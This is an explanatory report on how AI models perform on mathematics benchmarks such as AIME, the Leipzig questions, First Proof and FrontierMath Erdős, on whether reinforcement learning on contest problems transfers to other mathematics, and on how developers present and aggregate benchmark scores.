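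Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models had answered it correctly. In single attempts without tools, GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15, Claude Opus 4.7 13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 10 and Grok 4.3 6. GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek also have final-answer scores from MathArena. They rank in the same order on both tests, but GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 6.5 points on the competitions and by 29 questions on the Leipzig set. This is partly because GPT-5.5 ran at its highest effort, while Gemini ran at medium effort to avoid timeouts.

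The organisers then repeated the test three times.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts per question | Most solved by one model | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 9 configurations | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Extra attempts explain much of the progress in May. If a model has a probability p of solving a question on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts is

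1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were right. GPT-5.5 solved 75 at least once, and 52% of its attempts were right. The Leipzig organisers could identify a single correct attempt among 20 because they had an answer key. A mathematician working on a new question would have to identify it some other way.

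Some models also gave many more wrong answers than others. When Claude Opus 4.7 produced an answer, it was right 23% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini and 75% for GPT-5.5. This fits the BrokenArXiv result for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

By September, GPT-6 Astra could solve 91 questions in a single attempt. The rise from 44 to 91 overstates how much the models improved, because the September models could search the web and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code and 68 without it, at a slightly lower effort setting. Stump and colleagues add that the questions, but not the answers, had been public since June, and that some of the papers behind them had since appeared.

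The models' answers also helped correct the benchmark. During the later tests, the question writers changed four official answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Mistakes in answer keys are common at this level. According to Stump and colleagues, Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath in 2026 and found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. The correlation of 0.89 between the mock AIME and FrontierMath comes from scores that predate this review, so the true correlation could be somewhat stronger or weaker.

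### First Proof

The Leipzig questions have short answers, but most research results are proofs. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can write them. Researchers contribute problems from their own work that they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026), the project's first paper, divides research into choosing questions, developing theories and proving answers, and says the project tests only the last of these.

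*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reported results on ten problems in June. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The referees did not know which system had written a proof. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). Proofs in the top two categories counted as correct.

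*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that four systems took part and at least one of them solved seven of the ten problems. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five and the best system six or seven. Howlett gives ranges because some proofs were on the border between minor and major revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, was a scaffold in which ChatGPT-5.5 Pro could consult models from Anthropic and Google when it got stuck. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers count six correct solutions. They had no entry for one of the other problems because the connection to OpenAI's model kept failing.

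GPT-5.5 had scored nearly full marks on AIME and the USAMO that spring, but its Pro version, which thinks for longer, could prove only about half of these ten results.

A third batch followed in October, with ten new problems and a 24-hour limit.

| System | Models it used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
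| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Systems that used GPT-6 Astra solved nine, seven and four problems. No score for the model alone, on AIME or any other benchmark, could have predicted those differences. Cost didn't predict them well either. First Proof (2026) put it at $1,888 for ProofCouncil, $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone and about $2,000 for Humanize, which solved no problems.

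The organisers also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, to discourage systems from answering when they had no solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. So a system built on a Claude model can decline to answer, regardless of how Claude Opus 4.6 handled false statements earlier in the year.

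Humanize's result suggests that open models trail closed ones by more in research mathematics than their AIME scores indicate. Its base model, Kimi K3, is open-weight, so anyone can download it. Open models had caught up on AIME by June, when GLM-5.2 scored 99.2%, and Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months across general benchmarks. Yet First Proof's reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind. If GPT-6 Astra and Humanize were equally good, the seven problems on which their results differed would all favor the same system less than 2% of the time. The weakness could still lie in the scaffold rather than in Kimi K3, and other open models might do better.

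*From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed. ProofCouncil's rise from six or seven to nine is therefore only rough evidence of progress.

### Open problems

First Proof's problems all had known but unpublished solutions. In 2026, AI systems also began to solve open problems.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. In August OpenAI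 published ten more results. The tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to the announcement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

Lists of successes don't show how often a model fails, so Epoch AI set a fixed test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its 68 unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from Erdős's many hundreds for their importance and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and has to produce a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra reached five, at a cost of over $220,000.

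Requiring Lean makes the test much harder. The solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even so, GPT-5.5's score of 0% shows that a score of 97% on AIME guarantees little about whether a model can solve important open problems.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9%.

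One of these papers proved a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. There is a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by at most about √x. OpenAI's model proved a weaker bound of about x^(7/8). Earlier mathematicians had not proved a bound with any power of x below 1. For x = 10¹⁶, the new bound is about 10¹⁴, while the bound under the hypothesis is about 10⁸.

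By early December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis itself. They wrote the proof in Lean, and checking it took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who should receive its $1 million prize for a proof.

### Which doubts remain

The best systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so they could not have memorised the solutions. The worry that models with high competition scores had memorised old problems and could not do new mathematics therefore no longer applies to these systems, though it may still apply to a particular model's score on a particular exam. A statement in Scientific American that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems" was written before these results and is no longer true.

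It is less clear whether models can invent new methods. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* observed in 2026 that AI had so far made progress with existing ideas and techniques, often used in unexpected ways. The October paper on prime numbers partly fits this description. Leech and colleagues report that it introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

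None of these tests or results shows whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or build a new theory. In most cases people had posed the problem long before, and often they had identified it as important. AIME doesn't test these abilities either, so its scores don't help predict them.

The solutions also had more ordinary weaknesses in citation and writing. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in First Proof's third batch. After the second batch, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that missing citations on this scale might count as plagiarism in a human author. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average marks for how they were written. These results fit the title of Epoch AI's earlier interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

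It is also hard to say how well AIME scores forecast the breakthroughs. As with olympiad proofs, research results did follow rising AIME scores, but no one could have predicted from the scores when they would arrive. The companies obtained many of those results with internal models, on problems they chose themselves. Without AIME scores for those models and a record of how weaker models did on the same problems, nobody can calculate a correlation.

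### Olympiad scores and careers in people

Many people expect contest scores to predict a language model's research ability because they seem to do so in humans. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018) tested the link in humans using the 4,710 IMO participants from 1981 to 2000. About 22% of them later earned a doctorate in mathematics.

Each extra point on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is scored out of 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. A ten-point lead therefore corresponds to about 30% more publications. The pattern also holds among the 1,023 participants who earned a doctorate, so differences in who chose to become a mathematician don't fully explain it. Points on harder problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones.

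IMO scores alone explained only about 8% of the variation in participants' later publications and citations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If both measures followed a bell curve, the higher scorer in a pair of participants would go on to publish more about 59% of the time. This figure is lower than it would be in a broader group, because everyone at the IMO is already exceptionally good at contest mathematics.

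In people, the link between competition success and research success is most striking for major prizes. An IMO gold medallist is 50 times as likely to later win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten university. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) found that IMO gold medallists had won major science prizes at about 40 times the rate of MIT undergraduates, though only one in 56 had done so.

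Winning a medal does not seem to cause later success. Agarwal and Gaulé found no clear difference between the careers of students who narrowly earned a medal and those who narrowly missed one. But opportunity matters a great deal. Participants from low-income countries published 35% less than those from high-income countries with the same score, largely because fewer of them did a doctorate.

These studies concern the IMO, where students write proofs, rather than AIME. AIME scores may not predict research careers equally well, even though AIME is an early step in choosing the US IMO team.

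Even a strong correlation in people need not hold for models. Agarwal and Gaulé point out that IMO contestants work on problems with known solutions, for a few hours, without books or colleagues. To do well under those conditions, a student needs a talent that is also useful in research. A model can get the same score in other ways, such as by practising on far more contest problems than any student could attempt or by writing out calculations that a student would have no time for. Models' knowledge of the literature also gives them an advantage in research that contests hardly measure. Howlett reports that they are particularly good at finding obscure references and at working through well-known techniques that people find too tedious. A model could therefore be better or worse at research than its contest scores suggest.

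A student who does well at 17 has years of study ahead, so the score in the human studies also partly predicts how much that student will go on to learn. Released models have no equivalent to this later learning. A model usually stays the same until the developer replaces it, and the replacement may have been trained quite differently.

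## Does training on competition problems improve other mathematics?

To find out whether contest practice improves other mathematics, researchers train a model on contest problems and test its other skills before and after. Correlations between finished models can't answer this question.

### How the training works

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, describe a typical version, which they used to train an olympiad model called SU-01. The model writes several solutions to one problem. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each solution then gets a score called its advantage:

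advantage = r − average reward for that problem

If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then adjusts the model to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap on each adjustment stops a single batch from changing the model too much.

If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem gets a mix of right and wrong solutions 99% of the time, but one with a 1% chance gets a mix only 8% of the time. Developers therefore choose problems that the model sometimes solves.

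They also prefer problems with short answers. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of training methods, lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of rewarding final answers.

SU-01's checker first looks for an exact text match, then compares the two answers as mathematical expressions, and uses a language model only for the remaining cases. This stage of training left out 16,287 of the 25,254 training problems because they had no answer that the checker could verify reliably.

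*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer does not show which step led to success or failure. A lucky guess gets the same +0.75 reward as a sound argument.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far such training carries over within mathematics. They wrote 40 templates that a program fills in to generate problems of a chosen difficulty, which require about as much mathematical knowledge as AIME. They trained the model on one or two templates at a time to control which strategies it practised, then tested three kinds of generalisation.

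| Kind | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder version | Count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon form | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two skills together | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
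| Transformative: a new strategy | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 copies each of three letters can make |

The compositional test problem requires the model to factorise two polynomials and find their common factors. The polynomials are (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. In the transformative example, the practice problems teach the model to work through cases, which is impractical when n is large. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

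For each experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on 1,000 problems. Dziri (2025), one of the researchers, reports that accuracy in the exploratory experiments rose by an average of 38 percentage points on problems like those in training and 19 points on harder ones. The gains were 61 and 53 points for logic puzzles, but 31 and 8 points for geometry. The benefit also disappeared as difficulty increased. On highest common factor problems, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

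Training helped less on problems that combined two of the trained skills. It raised accuracy on one type of problem, about rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on most combinations rose by about 6 points or less. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, while the combination of common factors and polynomial roots did not improve at all.

The trained model often scored 0% on problems that needed a new strategy. Its accuracy rose by 10 points on one group of these problems, but only because the old method still worked on the simplest ones. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar ones but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on those that needed a new strategy.

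OMEGA is good evidence that training a small model on one or two problem types gives it a narrow skill. Its results may understate how much contest training helps in general, because developers usually train on thousands of varied problems, which expose a model to many strategies and combinations of them.

### The same problems, taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) used a broader set of mathematics problems to compare two training methods on the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning from the correct answers and another by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger Qwen model.

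| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation each roughly quadrupled the AIME scores. On OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems, scores rose 6 points with reinforcement learning and fell 3 with imitation. A large gain on AIME can come with little or no gain on another contest benchmark.

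The study's main measure, the Transferability Index, concerns other subjects:

index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on the mathematics tests

For tests such as conversational question answering and following instructions, the index was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after imitation. These figures don't measure transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. They also depend heavily on AIME, because relative gains are largest where a model's starting score is low. The rise from 13.0% to 55.7% counts as a gain of 328%, and the two AIME exams account for about nine tenths of the mathematics gain in the index.

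Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the advantage of reinforcement learning outside mathematics depends on the model. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one improved and the other got worse.

They also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions, using 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained model was usually more likely to be right on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the original when each model had 1,024 attempts per problem. This fits OMEGA's results, since a model that concentrates on its most successful strategies will do worse on problems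 that need a rare one.

Training may also have added strategies. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 solutions. But many of these strategies were probably not new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time.

### Learning mathematics or learning the test

Some experiments showed much wider transfer than OMEGA did. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic tasks raised a model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score by 22.3 points. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) reports that training only on geometry improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 12.1% on AMC problems and 4.0% on MATH-500.

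Training in other domains helps mathematics more than training in mathematics helps logic and puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model separately on data from four domains, including puzzles, and each improved its MATH-500 score. But the model got better at logic and puzzles mainly by practicing them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that the easier mathematics benchmarks were among those that gained most readily from training in other domains.

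One explanation is that Qwen models, which many of these studies use, can already do a lot of mathematics after their original training. Almost any further training in working through problems and giving a clear final answer may then raise their scores without teaching them new mathematics.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested this explanation by giving every model the same additional training before evaluating it. They first trained each model on a single question with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without showing it the answers, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often to that question. For AIME, the single question came from 2023 and the benchmark questions came from 2024 and 2025.

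One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, these versions led the original by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had received the same preparation, the lead nearly vanished, both on AIME and on other mathematics benchmarks. The main exception was a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. That version kept a consistent advantage.

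The researchers quickly reproduced much of the published gain without an answer key, which suggests that the original model could already do most of the mathematics. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless, because the preparation is itself a form of it. Practising on the test questions might also have inflated the scores, but models prepared on half of MATH-500 did almost as well on the other half.

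### From answers to proofs and back

Training on proofs can improve a model's final answers. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on olympiad proofs. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by a much larger model, then used reinforcement learning, with another language model marking each of its proofs out of 7. They tested it on two proof-based benchmarks and on IMO-AnswerBench, which marks only final answers.

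| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

The model's final-answer score, measured on IMO-AnswerBench, rose by nearly 12 points, although the model never trained on answer-only questions. Part of the rise may come from problems the model had already seen in training, because Qu and colleagues screened the training problems for overlap with the two proof-based benchmarks but don't mention screening them against IMO-AnswerBench.

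Proof training doesn't guarantee good final answers. Nomos-1, a larger model that another team trained to write proofs, scored 40.3% on IMO-ProofBench but only 49.0% on IMO-AnswerBench, below QED-Nano's starting score. There are no scores for Nomos-1 from before its proof training, so it is unclear whether that training lowered its final-answer score.

The evidence on the reverse question, whether training on final answers improves proofs, is less direct. An experienced evaluator on the QED-Nano team found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications in the original model's proofs, and attributed them to too much training on final answers. SU-01's developers added a second stage of training in which a language model judged whole proofs. On final-answer benchmarks, the finished model nearly matched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the strongest model of similar size. But it scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench,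 far above other models of similar size. Proof training therefore seems to add a skill that final-answer benchmarks barely measure.

Rewarding only final answers can still produce valid reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checked about 89,000 steps from correct solutions to a logic task by a model trained this way, and found that 94.6% were logically valid, compared with 98.2% for a model that had imitated correct proofs. On problems with images, however, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that such training raised accuracy from 51% to 54% but made the reasoning less reliable. Neither experiment tested mathematical proofs. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes an alternative for logic problems, in which the model states the premises, rule and conclusion of each step so that a program can check them.

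A statement can be disproved with a counterexample, which a program can often check. For example, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is always bounded. Dropping the word "closed" makes this theorem false, because 1/x is continuous but unbounded between 0 and 1. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on thousands of false statements of this kind.

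After imitating counterexamples, the model found valid ones for 35% of new false statements, up from 30%, but the share of true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised these rates to 50% and 65%, respectively. Zouak and colleagues also report that the new skill carried over to final-answer benchmarks, including MATH-500.

Much of the improvement at counterexamples may come from better answer formatting. Only 42% of the original model's responses contained an answer the checker could read, compared with 95% after reinforcement learning. Among readable answers, the original model was right 71% of the time and the trained model 53%, but the original may have produced readable answers mainly on easier problems.

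### From olympiad proofs to optimisation

Formal proofs make it easier to compare different kinds of mathematics, because a computer checks every step the same way. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in olympiad-level proofs in Lean. It tested this model on 400 undergraduate theorems from optimisation theory, such as facts about convex functions and about whether an algorithm reaches the best solution. The model proved 32% of them with a budget of 32 search attempts.

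The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on formal versions of two textbooks, but its results got worse. It learned to write valid steps in the textbooks' style that didn't advance the proof. One of their examples is the inequality

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ ÷ vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0

for positive uᵢ and vᵢ. Moving the vᵢ terms into a separate sum is valid, but it leaves a first sum that can be negative. With u = 1 and v = 2, the whole expression is about 0.31, but without the final v it is −1.69.

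A better method had the model search for its own proofs and learn from the successful ones. Further training taught it to prefer steps that led to a finished proof over valid steps that did not. The success rate rose to 55%, and the rate on theorems about algorithms rose from 17% to 49%. The model did no worse on an olympiad benchmark, and it solved 49 problems instead of 42 on ProofNet, a set of general undergraduate theorems.

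Olympiad training thus left a large gap in optimisation that specific practice could partly close. The experiment does not show how much the olympiad training helped, because the researchers did not test the model before that training. The experiment also concerns proofs about optimisation, which require a different skill from finding the best value or turning a business problem into equations.

### When the score becomes the target

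If developers train models to do well on AIME, its scores can become worse evidence of wider ability, even when no test problem leaks. Suppose a model's AIME score is g + s, where g is general mathematical ability and s is skill specific to such contests. Its score on another mathematics test is g + t, where t is skill specific to that test. If g, s and t vary independently across models, the correlation between the two scores is

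var(g) ÷ √((var(g) + var(s)) × (var(g) + var(t)))

If g has a variance of 1 and s and t each have a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.8. Suppose some developers train heavily on contest problems and others don't, so that the variance of s rises to 1. The correlation then falls to 1 ÷ √(2 × 1.25) ≈ 0.63. On average, general ability now accounts for 50% of one model's lead over another on AIME, down from 80%.

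Choosing among models can have a similar effect without extra training. A developer who makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best AIME score will tend to pick one with unusually high s as well as high g. If s and g vary equally among the versions, only half of the winner's lead over the average version will carry over to the other test.

If every developer trained equally hard for AIME, the correlation would stay the same, but a given score would indicate less general ability than it used to.

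Contamination raises scores only on problems the model has seen, whereas a model with high s has a real skill and will do just as well on next year's AIME. Each of four causes of a higher AIME score would leave a different pattern if it acted alone.

| Cause | New AIME-type problems | Other mathematics | Lead over the original model after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No gain | No gain | Remains on leaked problems |
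| Familiarity with the type of test | Gain | Gain on similar tests | Mostly disappears |
| Narrow contest skill | Gain | Little gain or a loss | Remains on AIME-type problems |
| Broader ability | Gain | Gain | Remains |

Familiarity is the explanation that best fits Wang and Heckel's results. If the further-trained models had led because they had memorised answers, the original model should not have caught up by practising without an answer key, unless it had memorised the answers too.

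Researchers could check whether contest practice teaches a narrow skill by training copies of one model with increasing amounts of practice. They would then test each copy on unpublished AIME-type problems and on proofs, optimisation and applied mathematics. The skill would be narrow if scores kept rising on the AIME-type problems but levelled off or fell on the rest.

Huan and colleagues' imitation experiment comes close to this pattern. The AIME 2025 score rose by 28 points, a relative gain nearly as large as on AIME 2024, while the OlympiadBench score fell by 3 points. But that fall was small, and reinforcement learning on the same problems raised all four scores, so the training method may matter as much as the choice of problems.

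## How should a mathematics leaderboard be read?

Most people first see a model's AIME score in a launch announcement, where the developer chooses which benchmarks to show and what ability each is supposed to measure. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines these choices in the press releases and blog posts for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and records 231 different benchmarks. According to the notes for the paper's dataset, *Benchmarking Cultures 25*, a benchmark counted only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure.

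AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed. HMMT 2025, a similar contest, appeared in 16.0%. To rank benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues used

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

so that a company with many releases wouldn't dominate. AIME 2025 came first. AIME 2024 came fifth, although its problems had been public since early 2024.

Western and Chinese developers also agreed on using AIME more than on using most tests. AIME 2025 ranked third in both groups, while the science test GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. Of all the benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. AIME is therefore convenient for comparing two companies' announcements, since it may be one of the few tests in both, but being widely used doesn't make it a better measure of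 mathematics.

### What developers say a score measures

Developers often describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers call it a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks, though their detailed counts cover coding and general knowledge tests rather than AIME.

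Calling an AIME score a measure of "reasoning" is a much broader claim than calling it a measure of "competition mathematics". The thirty contest problems are direct evidence of skill at competition mathematics, but they are evidence of reasoning only because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together.

Mathematics may also count twice in an announcement. All six of the "reasoning and knowledge" tests among the 15 most popular benchmarks include mathematics questions, and mathematics makes up 41% of one of them, Humanity's Last Exam. A model that is unusually good at mathematics can therefore look strong in two columns that seem independent.

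Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what their makers say they measure. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

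The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. The coding also involved judgement, and when two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review covers papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. AIME has no such paper, and the dataset from Baack and colleagues lists none for the 2024 or 2025 exams. The MAA wrote the problems to select students, and developers began using them without first having to argue that they measure anything in a language model. Other researchers have provided the evidence on that question, mostly after the scores became popular.

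### What has replaced the AIME column

Vals AI no longer runs AIME on new models, but its old table is still online. The table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place and includes no models released after mid-April 2026.

MathArena replaces its tests as models improve. It still actively maintains only one benchmark from its original 2025 study, Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. It has added tests based on newer contests, proofs, pictures and research questions, and it stops running older models on these added tests.

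Running every model on every test would cost too much, so MathArena estimates the missing scores. If a language model has taken four of six tests, a statistical model predicts its other two scores from those four and from other language models' results on all six. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, MathArena's overall ranking uses these estimates.

The estimates are least reliable for models with an unusual mix of skills. On final-answer competitions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those two models scored 14.2% and 16.2%, respectively, on BrokenArXiv, which tests whether a model will "prove" a false statement. An estimate based on final answers alone would probably have put Claude at about 15% on BrokenArXiv, but it scored 4.5%. Readers should therefore check whether a model's score on the test that matters to them was measured or estimated.

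Some general leaderboards have dropped contest mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its main index, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. None is AIME or any other dedicated mathematics test. The closest are a set of physics research problems and 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with a weight of 10%, so a model could rise on this index without getting better at mathematics.

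Model announcements in 2026 used several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. The developers of Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek-v4-Pro reported results on MathArena's tests. Some developers still reported AIME scores. LLM Reference's page *AIME 2025*, which tracks published scores, lists results for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 from June and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 from October, and Beam's developers reported an AIME 2026 score in November.

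A new theorem is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a high AIME score. But it is hard to compare models this way, because developers rarely try the same open problems, and their launch pages don't usually include the number of failed attempts.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Another way to avoid relying on one exam is to combine many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores arrive. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts

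score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is σ(0) = 50%. The slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a program adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can still compare models that never took the same test. If models X and Y both have scores on one benchmark, and Y and Z both have scores on another, it can compare X with Z. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty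 of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0.

GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. Here is what the formula predicts for them on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 3.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| Hard | 2.5 | 23% | 61% | 38 points |

The difference in capability is the same in both rows, but it produces almost no difference in score on the easy benchmark. That benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are near 100%, where the formula's curve is almost flat.

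The formula also works in reverse. If s is a model's score, then

C = D + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α

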